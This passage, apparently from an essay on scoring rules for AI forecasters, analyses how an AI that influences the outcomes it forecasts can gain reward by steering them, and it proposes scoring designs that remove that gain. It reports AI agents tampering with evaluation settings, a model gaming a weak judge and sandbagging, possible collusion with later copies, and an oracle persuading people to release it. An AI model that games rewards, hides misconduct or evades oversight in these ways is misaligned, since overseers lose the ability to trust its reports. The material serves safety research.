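is smallest. If all the weights are equal, each belief goes to the nearest point, as when a town assigns every house to its nearest school. Increasing one answer's weight enlarges its region but keeps the borders straight. In the example with three candidates, the border between "B" and "C" runs into the middle of a straight border around "A", which cannot happen in a power diagram.

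Power diagrams appear because expected payments are linear in p. Expanding |p − sᵢ|² − wᵢ gives |p|² − 2sᵢ·p + |sᵢ|² − wᵢ. The term |p|² is the same for every answer and the rest is linear in p, so the designer can choose payments that give the answer with the smallest value the highest expected payment. Conversely, the designer can turn any list of payments into points and weights. Frongillo describes algorithms that efficiently check whether a given set of regions is a power diagram, and shows that the designer often has little freedom in choosing the payments. If the answer names the most likely of three outcomes, for example, the designer can only rescale the payments and add an amount that does not depend on the answer.

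Rewards that elicit an honest answer may be hard to use for training. Frongillo and Waggoner note that directly training a classifier to maximize the share of labels it gets right is generally computationally hard. Developers instead use a smoother score to train the model to output a number, then determine the label from that number, for example from its sign.

### Scoring a coarsened outcome

A scorer who wants a full distribution over only some features of the outcome can apply a proper scoring rule to those features and ignore the others. In the two-bridge example, the expected score of any report then depends only on the forecaster's belief about total crossings. If the rule is strictly proper, the unique best report is the distribution the forecaster believes for the total, which statisticians call a marginal distribution.

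Scoring two features separately gives no information about how they are related. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 in London and 0.5 in Paris, scoring each city separately elicits both numbers but not the probability of rain in both cities, which could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

Frongillo proves that, except for reports at the edge of the possible range, any score that makes it optimal to report a marginal honestly is a proper score for the marginal plus a term that does not depend on the report. The theorem covers every property that is a linear function of the belief, including marginals. The added term may depend on the detail that the marginal discards, and a forecaster who could influence that detail would then have an incentive to do so.

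### Scoring only some outcomes

Sometimes the scorer cares about certain outcomes rather than certain features. An insurer might want to know how bad a flood could be and care little about the weather on dry days. However, scoring the forecaster only when a flood happens, or more generally multiplying the score by a weight that depends on the outcome, makes a proper scoring rule improper.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of no flood is 0.6, of a moderate flood 0.3 and of a severe flood 0.1. If the score counts only when a flood occurs, the expected score is 0.3 times the score for a moderate flood plus 0.1 times the score for a severe one. This is 0.4 times the expected score, for the same report, of someone who believes the probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Under any strictly proper rule, the best report is therefore 0, 0.75 and 0.25, so the forecaster reports that a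 flood is certain. Less extreme weights distort the report less. For example, if the score always counts but is doubled when a flood occurs, the best report is about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, examine what happens when people judge forecasts only after extreme events. Their examples include the attention paid to economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08. They also discuss the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after a trial over the failure to warn the public. Higher courts later cleared the scientists. A forecaster who expects this kind of scrutiny does well to predict calamity every time. (Marketing researchers had used the phrase "forecaster's dilemma" in 1995 for a different problem, that of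 forecasts that might change the outcome.)

In a simulation with 10,000 cases, Lerch and colleagues compared three forecasters of a quantity made up of a predictable part and random noise. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. The "unconditional" forecaster always reported the long-run average, and the "extremist" knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to it. Their average scores, as minus the squared error, were:

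| Forecaster | All cases | Largest 5 per cent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −0.67 | −2.12 |
| Unconditional | −0.99 | −4.30 |
| Extremist | −6.96 | −1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts were by far the worst overall but the best on the largest outcomes. Noise accounted for two thirds of the variance, so most very large outcomes were partly due to unpredictable luck. The largest 5 per cent of outcomes averaged about 2.1. For these, the perfect forecasts averaged about 0.7 and the extremist's averaged about 3.2, which was slightly closer to the actual average.

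Selection of this kind can happen without anyone intending it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, and people quickly ask whether the forecast had predicted the demand. The paper points out that even sorting past forecasts by outcome biases the comparison. A developer who reviewed an AI system's forecasts only after something had gone wrong would have the same problem.

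Weights are harmless if the scorer fixes them before the forecast and they do not depend on what happens. For example, a scorer may count flood forecasts for cities ten times as heavily as those for farmland. Lerch and colleagues note that grouping past cases by forecast, instead of by outcome, avoids the bias. But if the scorer announced in advance that only certain forecasts would count, the forecaster could choose whether to be scored.

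### Merging the ignored outcomes

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2016) describes one of the two main ways to focus on some outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. When a flood happens, the scorer divides the reported probabilities of a moderate and a severe flood by their sum and scores the result. When there is no flood, the score is zero. Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities are 0.6 for no flood, 0.3 for a moderate flood and 0.1 for a severe one. The forecaster then has no reason to exaggerate the risk of a flood or to report it truthfully. Reports of 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 get the same score as the honest one, because all three make a moderate flood three times as likely as a severe one.

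Holzmann and Klar suggested adding a separate score for whether the outcome falls in the region of interest. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains that this can be any strictly proper rule for a yes/no event. Under the combined score, a forecaster does as well as possible only by reporting the true probability of every outcome in the region.

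The other solution is censoring, which merges all the ignored outcomes into one and then applies an ordinary scoring rule. Suppose the 0.6 probability of no flood consists of 0.4 for dry weather and 0.2 for harmless rain. The censored outcomes are "no flood", "moderate flood" and "severe flood", and the best report is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. The forecaster receives a score whatever happens, but the split between dry weather and harmless rain does not affect it. Censoring is a form of coarsening, and it is strictly proper for the same reason as the score for total bridge traffic.

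Diks and colleagues proposed a censored version of the logarithmic score in 2011. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all strictly proper scoring rules. For the logarithmic score, censoring gives the same result as Holzmann and Klar's method with a logarithmic score added for the region, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The two methods can differ for other rules, and censoring does not require the scorer to choose an additional rule.

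An example from de Punder and colleagues illustrates the differences. A vase holds one silver, two orange and three blue balls, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes that the numbers are one, four and one, while his friend Pam believes that they are two, one and three. Jim is right about his chance of winning, but Pam's beliefs are closer to the truth overall. Their expected logarithmic scores under four methods are:

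| Method | Jim | Pam |
|---|---|---|
| Score all three colours | −1.33 | −1.13 |
| Score only when the ball is silver | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| Rescale probabilities within "silver" | 0 | 0 |
| Merge orange and blue | −0.45 | −0.52 |

Scoring only silver draws favours Pam, because she overestimates the chance of silver. Rescaling cannot separate Pam from Jim, because the region contains only one outcome and its rescaled probability is always 1. Censoring merges the ignored outcomes into one and keeps their total probability, so it is the only method that favours Jim, who is right about the chance of winning. Because it keeps that total, a forecaster who could move probability into or out of the merged outcome would still have an incentive to do so.

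Censoring can also make it easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones. De Punder and colleagues prove that the most powerful test of one candidate distribution against another on a region of interest uses the ratio of their censored likelihoods. In their applications to financial risk, inflation and climate data, censored scores typically ruled out more forecasting models as possibly the best than other ways of focusing on a region did.

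An older approach selects questions instead of outcomes. The continuous ranked probability score, a common rule for numerical forecasts, adds up Brier scores for every question of the form "Will the outcome be at most z?". A scorer interested in rainfall above 50 millimetres can add up only the scores for z above 50. Each of these questions has an answer even on a dry day, so the forecaster cannot gain by exaggerating. This has the same effect as merging all amounts up to 50 millimetres into one outcome. But if the region of interest is 10 to 20 millimetres, the score still depends on how the remaining probability is divided between less than 10 and more than 20. A scorer who wants to ignore that division has to merge both ranges.

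Medical researchers often have to merge outcomes this way. If a study ends after five years, they know that some patients survived longer but not how much longer. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) treats all survival times beyond the cut-off as a single outcome and applies a proper scoring rule. This can elicit a forecaster's probabilities that a patient will die at each point in the five years or survive beyond them, but two forecasters who disagree only about the sixth year receive the same score.

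## Scoring only what steering leaves unchanged

Merging outcomes can remove the incentive to steer as well as the incentive to exaggerate. If the scorer merges all the outcomes among which the AI can shift probability, steering no longer changes the AI's expected score. Sometimes the scorer can keep more information, and the convexity of G, the best expected score, determines exactly how much.

### A forecast with one steerable part

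Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a storm will hit a town on Saturday and whether the town will cancel its fair. The AI cannot influence the storm, but the town's decision depends partly on what the AI reports and does. Let Y be 1 if the storm comes and 0 if it does not, and let X be 1 if the town cancels and 0 if the fair goes ahead. Before any steering, the AI believes:

| | Town cancels (X = 1) | Fair goes ahead (X = 0) | Total |
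|---|---|---|---|
| Storm (Y = 1) | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| No storm (Y = 0) | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The designer pays the quadratic score, which is twice the reported probability of the outcome that occurs, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this is the Brier score in different units. An honest forecaster expects to earn the sum of the squared probabilities, so here

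G = 0.54² + 0.06² + 0.08² + 0.32² = 0.404

If the AI persuades the town to cancel the fair regardless of the weather, the probabilities in the first column become 0.60 and 0.40 and those in the second become zero. G rises by 0.116 to 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52. The AI would gain just as much if the town always held the fair, cancelled it only in a storm, or held it only in a storm. Any policy that makes the decision predictable from the weather earns the same score, whether it is sensible or dangerous.

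If the designer scores only the storm forecast, G is 0.52 whatever happens to the fair, so the AI gains nothing by steering. It also has no reason to misreport the chance of a storm, because its report does not affect the storm. That chance is the same before and after the forecast becomes public, so the report is honest both by Chan's standard and by that of Oesterheld and colleagues.

### Deriving the limit from convexity

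Whether a better rule could reward some information about the fair without also rewarding steering depends on the directions in which the AI can shift its belief. A direction d is a list of changes, one for each outcome's probability, that add up to zero. For example, d might add 0.01 to the probability of "storm, town cancels" and subtract 0.01 from that of "storm, fair goes ahead".

For any report, let s be the list of payments it earns, one for each outcome. The expected payment under belief P is s·P, the sum of each payment times its outcome's probability. If the belief moves from P to P + d, the expected payment changes by s·d.

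Suppose that the AI can shift its belief from P to either P + d or P − d, and the designer wants it to gain from neither. Then

G(P + d) ≤ G(P) and G(P − d) ≤ G(P)

But P is halfway between the other two beliefs, so convexity requires

G(P) ≤ ½G(P + d) + ½G(P − d)

All three inequalities can hold only if G has the same value at all three beliefs. The same reasoning applies to smaller shifts in the same direction, so G must be constant from P − d to P + d.

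This also restricts the payments. Let s be the payments for a report that is best under P, so their expected value is G(P) under P and G(P) + s·d under P + d. The second value cannot be more than G(P + d), which equals G(P), so s·d cannot be positive. Under P − d the expected value is G(P) − s·d, so by the same argument s·d cannot be negative. Therefore s·d is zero, and steering along d does not change the expected payment. This step relies on the link between shared best reports and flat stretches of G that Frongillo and Kash used to show that some properties are not elicitable.

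So if the AI can steer both ways from every belief, steering does not change the expected value of any payment list the AI would ever choose. Each such report then has the same expected score under any two beliefs that differ only by steering. The same reports are best under both beliefs, so no scoring rule that meets the condition can distinguish them. The designer can elicit at most the expectations that steering cannot change.

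The designer can elicit all of these expectations at once by adding together a separate reward for each. Let f be a number that depends on the outcome, with an expectation m that steering cannot change. The reward for a report of r is 2rf − r², the same rule that elicits mean rainfall through small bets. The AI does best by reporting m, which gives it an average reward of m², an amount it cannot influence.

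In the storm example, the AI can shift probability between the two columns in each row separately. Steering therefore leaves the expectation of f unchanged only if f has the same value in both columns of each row. This means f can depend only on the weather, so the designer can elicit only the chance of a storm. More generally, each independent direction of steering removes one number from what the designer can learn. A belief about four outcomes has three free numbers, because the probabilities add up to one. Here the AI can steer in two independent directions, so the designer can learn only one number. If the town had ten options instead of two, the belief would have 19 free numbers, and steering would remove 18 of them.

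### What the argument assumes

The derivation does not depend on when the AI steers. Steering leaves the expected payment for each report unchanged, so the AI gains nothing by acting before it reports, by choosing a report for its effect on the town, or by acting afterwards. For the same reason, coarsening escapes the result of Oesterheld and colleagues that honest reports are almost never optimal when they influence the outcome. Honesty requires G to be flat in the direction in which the report pushes the outcome, which happens only by coincidence under a strictly proper rule. A designer who scores only the storm deliberately makes G flat in that direction by giving up strict properness over the full table.

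The AI must be able to steer in both directions. If it can raise the chance of cancellation but not lower it, G only has to avoid rising as cancellation becomes more likely. This weaker condition is related to the one Shi and colleagues studied for rules that do not reward harmful actions. A one-sided condition also applies at the edge of the table, where an AI already certain of cancellation cannot make it more likely.

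The AI must also have no other reward that its forecast can affect. Suppose another part of its training rewards it with 0.4 whenever the town cancels the fair, and each percentage point added to the storm forecast makes cancellation half a point likelier. Overstating the chance of a storm by x then gains the AI 0.2x and loses it 2x² under the quadratic score. Its total reward is highest at x = 0.05, so it reports 65 per cent instead of 60. Leaving the fair out of the score removes the score's own incentive to steer, but the AI can still use the storm forecast to influence the fair if it has another reason to. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) makes a similar point about people who use a scored report to screen the reporter. Their decision rule makes the reporter's payoff depend on the report, so they cannot also expect the report to be truthful.

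### Two related theorems

The closest published counterpart to this argument concerns data the scorer lacks. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) consider a drug company that has studied what fraction of patients a new drug helps. A regulator suspects the company may falsify its results, but can afford to test the drug on only one randomly chosen patient. If the company's pay depends on its report and that patient's result, the regulator can elicit the company's mean estimate. It cannot elicit how uncertain the company is, because two companies with the same mean expect the same test result. With two patients, the regulator can also elicit the variance.

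Azrieli and colleagues prove a general result that payments based on an observation can elicit only the forecaster's probabilities for that observation and anything that follows from them. So if the observation is the storm and the unobserved quantity is the full table, a score based on the storm elicits only the storm's probability. The reason a designer who can see what happened to the fair should ignore it comes from the convexity of G, not from this theorem.

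In both problems, once the designer has restricted the payments, the beliefs that the scorer cannot tell apart form parallel lines or flat surfaces. Azrieli and colleagues use this geometry to show that the most likely value of an unknown quantity is surprisingly hard to elicit, because any data that can elicit it can also elicit the entire belief. The same reasoning applies to steering. Suppose the designer asks which of the four combinations of weather and decision is most likely, and the AI gives each a probability of 0.25. Shifting a little probability from "storm, fair goes ahead" to "storm, town cancels" makes the latter the most likely, and the opposite shift makes the former the most likely. Payments that steering cannot affect give each answer the same expected score under both beliefs, so they cannot elicit the right answer in both cases.

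Another of their results suggests that leaving the fair out of the score does not weaken the incentive to be honest about the storm. If two continuous scoring rules give an honest forecaster the same expected score under every belief, they also impose the same expected loss for any given lie. So scoring the fair as well, without changing the expected score for honesty, would not punish a false storm forecast more heavily.

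In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a forecaster that steers outcomes through its advice. A firm asks an expert which action to take and what will happen if it takes that action, and then follows the recommendation. The expert also predicts evidence that the firm will see before acting and that the expert cannot influence. The Brier score works as usual for predictions of this evidence, but using it to score the predicted outcome of the action distorts the advice. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad action has one certain outcome. With the Brier score written so that higher is better, an honest expert expects a score of 0.1 after recommending the best action and 1 after recommending the bad one.

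Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that never rewards bad advice can strictly reward the expert for truthfully reporting the recommended action's expected benefit to the firm, but not for truthfully reporting anything else about the distribution of that action's outcome, such as its variance. The expected benefit is an exception because the designer in their setting wants the expert to steer towards good outcomes instead of being indifferent.

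### Contrasts that survive limited steering

Steering leaves more information unchanged if the AI's influence follows a known pattern. Suppose that whatever the AI does, it shifts the same amount of probability between the columns in both rows. If it adds 0.05 to "storm, town cancels", for example, it also adds 0.05 to "no storm, town cancels" and takes 0.05 from each of the cells on the right. The AI can then steer along only one direction, so two numbers should stay unchanged.

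One is still the chance of a storm. The other is the difference between the two probabilities in the left-hand column. Let f be 1 if there is a storm and the town cancels, −1 if there is no storm and the town cancels, and 0 if the fair goes ahead. The expectation of f is

0.54 − 0.08 = 0.46

Adding the same amount to both cells does not change the difference between them. Statisticians call this difference a contrast, meaning a weighted sum whose weights add up to zero. The contrast gives the designer some information about how closely the town's decision follows the weather, even though the AI can influence how often the town cancels.

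The designer has to score the AI's report r with 2rf − r². If the AI reports 0.46, its score is about 0.71 when the town cancels the fair and a storm comes, −1.13 when the town cancels and no storm comes, and −0.21 when the fair goes ahead. The expected score is 0.46², or about 0.21, however much probability the AI moves within the pattern.

Squared error would seem to be the obvious alternative, since it also elicits means. But

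−(r − f)² = 2rf − r² − f²

and the AI can influence the last term by steering. Here f² is 1 whenever the town cancels and 0 otherwise, so squared error in effect charges the AI one unit for every cancellation. By moving 0.08 of probability in each row from "town cancels" to "fair goes ahead", the AI can reduce the chance of cancellation from 0.62 to 0.46. Its expected score rises by 0.16, even though its honest report of 0.46 stays the same.

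The scorer can also remove the term by tossing a coin. It records "yes" if the town cancels and a storm comes, "no" if the town cancels and no storm comes, and the result of a 50/50 coin toss if the fair goes ahead. The probability of "yes" is 0.54 + 0.38/2 = 0.73, and moving the same amount of probability in both rows does not change it. The scorer then applies the ordinary Brier score to this yes/no result. Averaged over the coin toss, this score is the same rule as 2rf − r² in different units.

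Deliberately adding noise to data does not necessarily reduce what payments can elicit, even if the noise would hamper a statistician. In the drug example, Azrieli and colleagues show that the regulator can still elicit the mean if there is a 10 per cent chance that a coin toss replaces the patient's result, though it may have to use larger payments to keep the incentives as strong. If the recorded result is wrong half the time, the regulator can elicit nothing.

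A contrast works only if its weights match the exact pattern of the AI's influence. Suppose the AI can instead make cancellation 10 percentage points more likely whatever the weather. Storms have a probability of 0.60, so this adds 0.06 to the probability of "storm, town cancels" but only 0.04 to that of "no storm, town cancels". The difference rises from 0.46 to 0.48, and the AI gains about 0.019. The designer could have prevented this with different weights, such as 2 for a cancellation with a storm and −3 for one without, which give an expectation of 0.84 before and after the shift. But these weights would reward steering if the AI shifted both probabilities by equal amounts. Scoring the storm alone is safe in both cases because it requires only that the AI cannot influence the storm.

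### A coarser report can still pay for steering

As in the two-bridge example, a coarser report does not remove the incentive to steer, and can strengthen it. Suppose the AI only has to say which of two results is more likely, and receives 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If one result has probability p, the AI's best expected score is the larger of p and 1 − p, so moving p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises that score by 0.4. Under the Brier score, which also has a range of 1 for a yes/no event, the same shift raises it by 0.16.

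With so few possible reports, G consists of straight segments, but these need not be flat. Between 0.5 and 1, the AI always names the same result, and every percentage point of steering adds 0.01 to its expected score, because the one-word answer is in effect a fixed-size bet on that result.

A coarse report is harmless if the AI cannot influence the outcome. If the AI receives 1 for correctly saying whether a storm is more likely than not, it expects 0.6 whatever happens to the fair. If it receives 1 for correctly naming the town's decision, it expects 0.62 without steering and can raise that to 1 by making the decision certain.

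### Scoring the unsteerable part only some of the time

The storm forecast is safe to score only if the scorer checks it whether or not the town cancels. If people check the forecast only after a cancellation, to see whether the town made the right decision, the AI has some control over whether anyone scores it, even though the forecast concerns only the weather.

The best possible Brier score is 0, so being scored can never raise the AI's reward, only lower it. Given the probabilities in the table, its best report is the chance of a storm if the town cancels, which is 0.54/0.62, or about 0.87. It then expects a score of about −0.07. It can raise this to 0 by persuading the town to hold the fair, since nobody will then check the forecast.

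The designer might try to fix this by adding 1 to every score. Adding a constant doesn't affect incentives in ordinary scoring, but here it reverses them, because the AI gets the extra point only when the town cancels. Its expected score is about 0.55 without steering and 0.76 if the town always cancels. No constant makes the AI indifferent to when the town cancels. Suppose it receives c plus its Brier score for every check. Its expected score is then 0.6c if the town cancels exactly when a storm comes, and 0 if the town never cancels. These are equal only if c is 0, and in that case the AI still expects a higher score if the town never cancels than if it always does.

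The reported 0.87 is also misleading as an overall chance of a storm, for the same reason as in the flood example. If checking every forecast is too expensive, the scorer can use a lottery that the AI cannot influence to choose which ones to check. This reduces the average size of the incentives but does not favour either decision by the town.

### Numbers that nobody scores

If a designer scores only the storm but asks the AI to report the whole table, the AI has no incentive to report the extra numbers honestly. Any table whose rows add up to 0.60 and 0.40 gets the same score, including one in which cancellation is certain and one in which it is impossible. Under the narrower pattern of steering, the designer can also score the contrast, but the AI can still report any chance of cancellation from 0.46 to 0.74 without lowering its score.

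An AI that is indifferent between reports may still tell the truth, perhaps because its earlier training favoured accurate statements. But the score doesn't reward it for doing so, so any small incentive from elsewhere can determine what it reports. These reports may also have the most influence. If the town reads that cancellation is 95 per cent likely, vendors may stay away and make the cancellation necessary.

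The designer can avoid the problem by not asking for numbers that don't affect the score, or at least by not publishing them. A compromise is to score the storm in full and add a small fraction of the score for the whole table. If that fraction is one hundredth, the AI gains only about 0.001 from the table score by making the town always cancel, but the penalty for misreporting the table shrinks by the same factor. If the AI's report itself affects the town's decision, adding even a tiny fraction of the table score also brings back the incentive to exaggerate. The best report about the fair is then usually false, just as it would be if the table were scored in full.

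### When the AI has a slight influence

A widely read AI system can influence most outcomes at least slightly. But if its influence on the scored part is small, it can gain little by steering.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. For a yes/no outcome, it is simply the change in probability. Suppose that nothing the AI does or reports can move the distribution of Y by more than a distance e. Let B be the range of the scoring rule, meaning the highest possible score minus the lowest. Then

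gain from steering ≤ B × e

To see why, take the payments s for any report. The AI gains most if it shifts probability from the outcome with the lowest payment to the outcome with the highest. It can shift at most e, and the payments differ by at most B. If P is the distribution of Y when the AI reports honestly and does not steer, and Q is the distribution when it does something else, then

expected score under Q ≤ expected score of the same report under P + Be ≤ G(P) + Be

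The second inequality holds because no report scores better under P than the honest one. The argument covers influence through actions and through the report itself.

For example, suppose the AI can raise the chance that the weather station records a storm from 0.60 to 0.61. The Brier score for a yes/no event runs from −1 to 0, so B is 1 and the gain cannot exceed 0.01. The actual gain is about 0.002. After a report of 0.61, the scores for "storm" and "no storm" differ by 0.22, so shifting the probability by one percentage point can gain at most 0.0022. The two scores differ by close to the full range only when the forecaster reports near-certainty.

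The logarithmic score has no lowest value, so B is infinite and the bound is useless. By reducing a probability from 0.01 to 0, the AI would gain about 0.056, or 5.6 times the shift. By reducing it from 0.001 to 0, the AI would gain about 7.9 times the shift, and the multiple grows without limit as the starting probability gets smaller. The designer can restore a bound by limiting reports to between 0.01 and 0.99, which makes B about 4.6, but the AI can then no longer report that something is less likely than 1 per cent.

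A small gain from influencing the outcome can come with a larger error in the report. Suppose that a storm forecast of 65 per cent or more alarms someone enough to interfere with the weather station, which raises the chance of a recorded storm from 0.60 to 0.61, while a lower forecast has no effect. An honest report of 0.60 has an expected Brier score of −0.24. A report of 0.65 overstates the new probability by four percentage points, which lowers the expected score by 0.0016, but the outcome is also more predictable, which raises it by about 0.0021. The false report therefore scores about 0.0005 better on average than the honest one. Under the Brier score, the error can be as large as the square root of the gain, so an influence of one percentage point could in principle make an error of up to 10 points worthwhile.

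The error bound from Oesterheld and colleagues depends instead on how fast the probability responds to small changes in the report. For the quadratic score with n outcomes, the distance between the best report and the true distribution is at most the rate of influence times √((n − 1)/n). If the rate is never above 0.01, this distance is also below 0.01. Their bound is stronger when the audience reacts smoothly, but it does not cover the weather station example, where the probability jumps at a threshold. The bound B × e also covers jumps, and the designer only needs to know how far the AI can move the outcome in total.

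Small gains can add up if one action affects many forecasts. An AI that could shift the probabilities of 1,000 separately scored yes/no outcomes by one percentage point each might gain up to 10 in total under the Brier score. That maximum equals the gain from changing ten forecasts from certain and wrong to certain and right.

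## How to tell whether an outcome is beyond an AI system's influence

Excluding outcomes the AI can influence from the score works only if the designer can identify them. An outcome is beyond the AI's influence if neither the AI's actions nor its report can affect, directly or indirectly, what the scorer records as the outcome.

To apply this test, the designer draws a diagram with a point for each relevant event and an arrow from each event to any other event it directly affects. A path of influence is a chain of arrows, each starting where the last one ended. In the storm example, the weather affects both the town's decision and the weather station's reading, while the AI's report directly affects only the town's decision. No chain runs from the report to the reading, so the storm passes the test. The fair fails because the report can affect it through the town's decision.

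If the diagram is complete, an outcome that passes the test has the same probability distribution whatever the AI does or reports. Some outcomes that fail also have this property, so the test can reject a safe outcome. In the two-bridge example, the total fails because the forecast has two paths to it, one through the traffic on each bridge, but the two effects cancel out.

### Correlation with a steerable variable

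The storm is correlated with the town's decision, which the AI can influence. Given the probabilities in the earlier table, the chance of a storm is 0.87 if the town cancels the fair and 0.16 if it does not. The AI might therefore seem able to make a storm more likely by persuading the town to cancel.

The AI cannot change the chance of a storm by influencing whether the town cancels its fair. The two are correlated only as long as the town responds to the weather. If the AI persuades the town to cancel every time, the chance of a storm remains 0.60, and a cancellation is no longer evidence of one. The AI's expected score depends on how probabilities change when it acts, which can differ from how they change when someone learns a fact. A designer who refused to score anything correlated with the fair would lose the storm forecast without making the system safer.

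A lack of correlation between an AI's conduct and an outcome does not show that the AI cannot influence that outcome. If an AI has never interfered with a weather station, the station's past readings will be unrelated to its conduct, even if it could alter future readings.

### Past events and their records

Nobody can change a past event, such as whether it rained yesterday, but the event is safe to score only if the AI also cannot influence the record of it. The score depends on that record, so an AI that can edit it, or mislead the person who keeps it, can influence its score. One precaution is to store a copy of the record before the AI starts work, somewhere that neither the AI nor anyone who reads its reports can alter it.

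The diagram should also include the software that computes the score. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside systems and into some of the company's own, where they changed evaluation settings.

### Forecasts scored against later forecasts

Sometimes the record is another report by the same AI. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun considers a model that cares only about rewards it receives soon after answering. Its developers trained it on questions that resolve within a month. If asked in August about an election in November, it might give an answer that merely looks impressive, because such answers earned quick rewards in training.

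Arun's solution is a chain of short forecasts. In August the model predicts what it will predict in September, in September it predicts what it will predict in October, and in October it predicts the election. The reward for each forecast depends on how close it is to the next one, and the reward for the last depends on the election result. If the model reports its true probability in October, its best forecast in September is the average of the probabilities it might report in October, which equals its September probability that the candidate will win. The same reasoning applies to August. If the last reward didn't depend on the real result, the forecasts could match each other at any number.

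This scheme fails the causal test because the model produces the outcomes that determine most of its scores. It can still elicit honest forecasts if the model at each step maximizes only that step's reward. Suppose instead that the model maximizes its total reward, and the penalty at each step is the squared error. In August it gives a candidate a 50 per cent chance, and in September it learns that the candidate is certain to win. Honest reports of 0.5, 1 and 1 lead to a total penalty of 0.25. Reports of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.83 reduce the total to about 0.08, because splitting one large error into three small ones lowers the sum of squares. The model would therefore understate the candidate's chances in both September and October. Arun mentions the risk that a model might collude with its later copies, but is unsure how serious it is.

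Biases can also build up along the chain. If the model has an optimistic bias that adds two percentage points to every report, October's forecast is two points too high, September's is four and August's is six. Arun expects training to correct this, since each step produces an error that the developers can see. The chain does not fix the problem of forecasts that influence the election itself. Arun also warns against using it to predict whether AI systems will seize control, because those systems might then be the ones giving the final reward.

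### Confessions about finished conduct

A model's past conduct seems a good candidate for an outcome it cannot influence. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting what it did. After answering a user, the model is instructed to write a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. If it did, the model could earn a better confession score by misbehaving in ways that were easy to describe.

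OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, since superseded, to confess in this way. Across evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all answers, in which case more than 4.4 per cent of the misbehaviour went unconfessed.

A confession cannot change the conduct it describes, but it can change the reward model's verdict, which is the recorded outcome. The reward model lacks the ground truth about what happened. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty should nevertheless be the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 per cent chance, so the model does better by cheating.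 A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so. If the reward model accepts such an admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than lying.

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions of the model it was training. Some tasks required sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge got worse at detecting failures. Yet the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model being trained admitted nearly all of its failures.

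The argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to explain. If the judge would notice a hidden trick 1 per cent of the time but misunderstand a truthful account of it 10 per cent of the time, and either would reduce the model's reward by the same amount, the model earns more reward on average by keeping quiet. A later training run did worse on a test for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Barak and colleagues found that in most of these failures the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it was avoiding a score that would prevent its deployment. They also note that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about and still not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

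### Hiding the answer before scoring it

If an AI can influence an outcome, the designer can try to block that influence. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an arbitrarily intelligent AI can affect the world only through its answers, and that at least one of those answers would eventually persuade people to release it. They propose a counterfactual oracle, which receives a score only when nobody reads its answer.

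Each time the oracle answers a question, a lottery decides what happens next. Usually the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally an "erasure" occurs: people never see the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. If S is the score, the oracle's expected reward is

probability of erasure × expected S, given erasure

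The probability of erasure is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one with the highest expected score when nobody reads it. An unread answer cannot affect the outcome, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. An answer that persuaded people to release the oracle would earn nothing, because they would have read it. The oracle must also be unable to influence the lottery that decides which answers are erased, just as it must be unable to influence the lottery that selects which storm forecasts to check.

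Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 0 to 25. If people saw it, each company made 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have made plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts nobody saw, and its error on these fell to zero. Its public forecasts remained wrong, because profits came out 30 per cent higher than forecast.

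The design restricts which questions people can ask. The automatic system must be able to check the answer during an erasure, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone then tests the treatment without having read the forecast. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would anticipate this and forecast what happens after people read the second one's answer.

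*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the AI uses for planning. People then don't have to discard real answers, but the forecast's accuracy is limited by how well the AI models a world in which nobody reads it.

### The objection that a hidden answer describes the wrong world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because the person asking does read it. If the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, an honest answer to that question describes a different situation from the one the reader is in.

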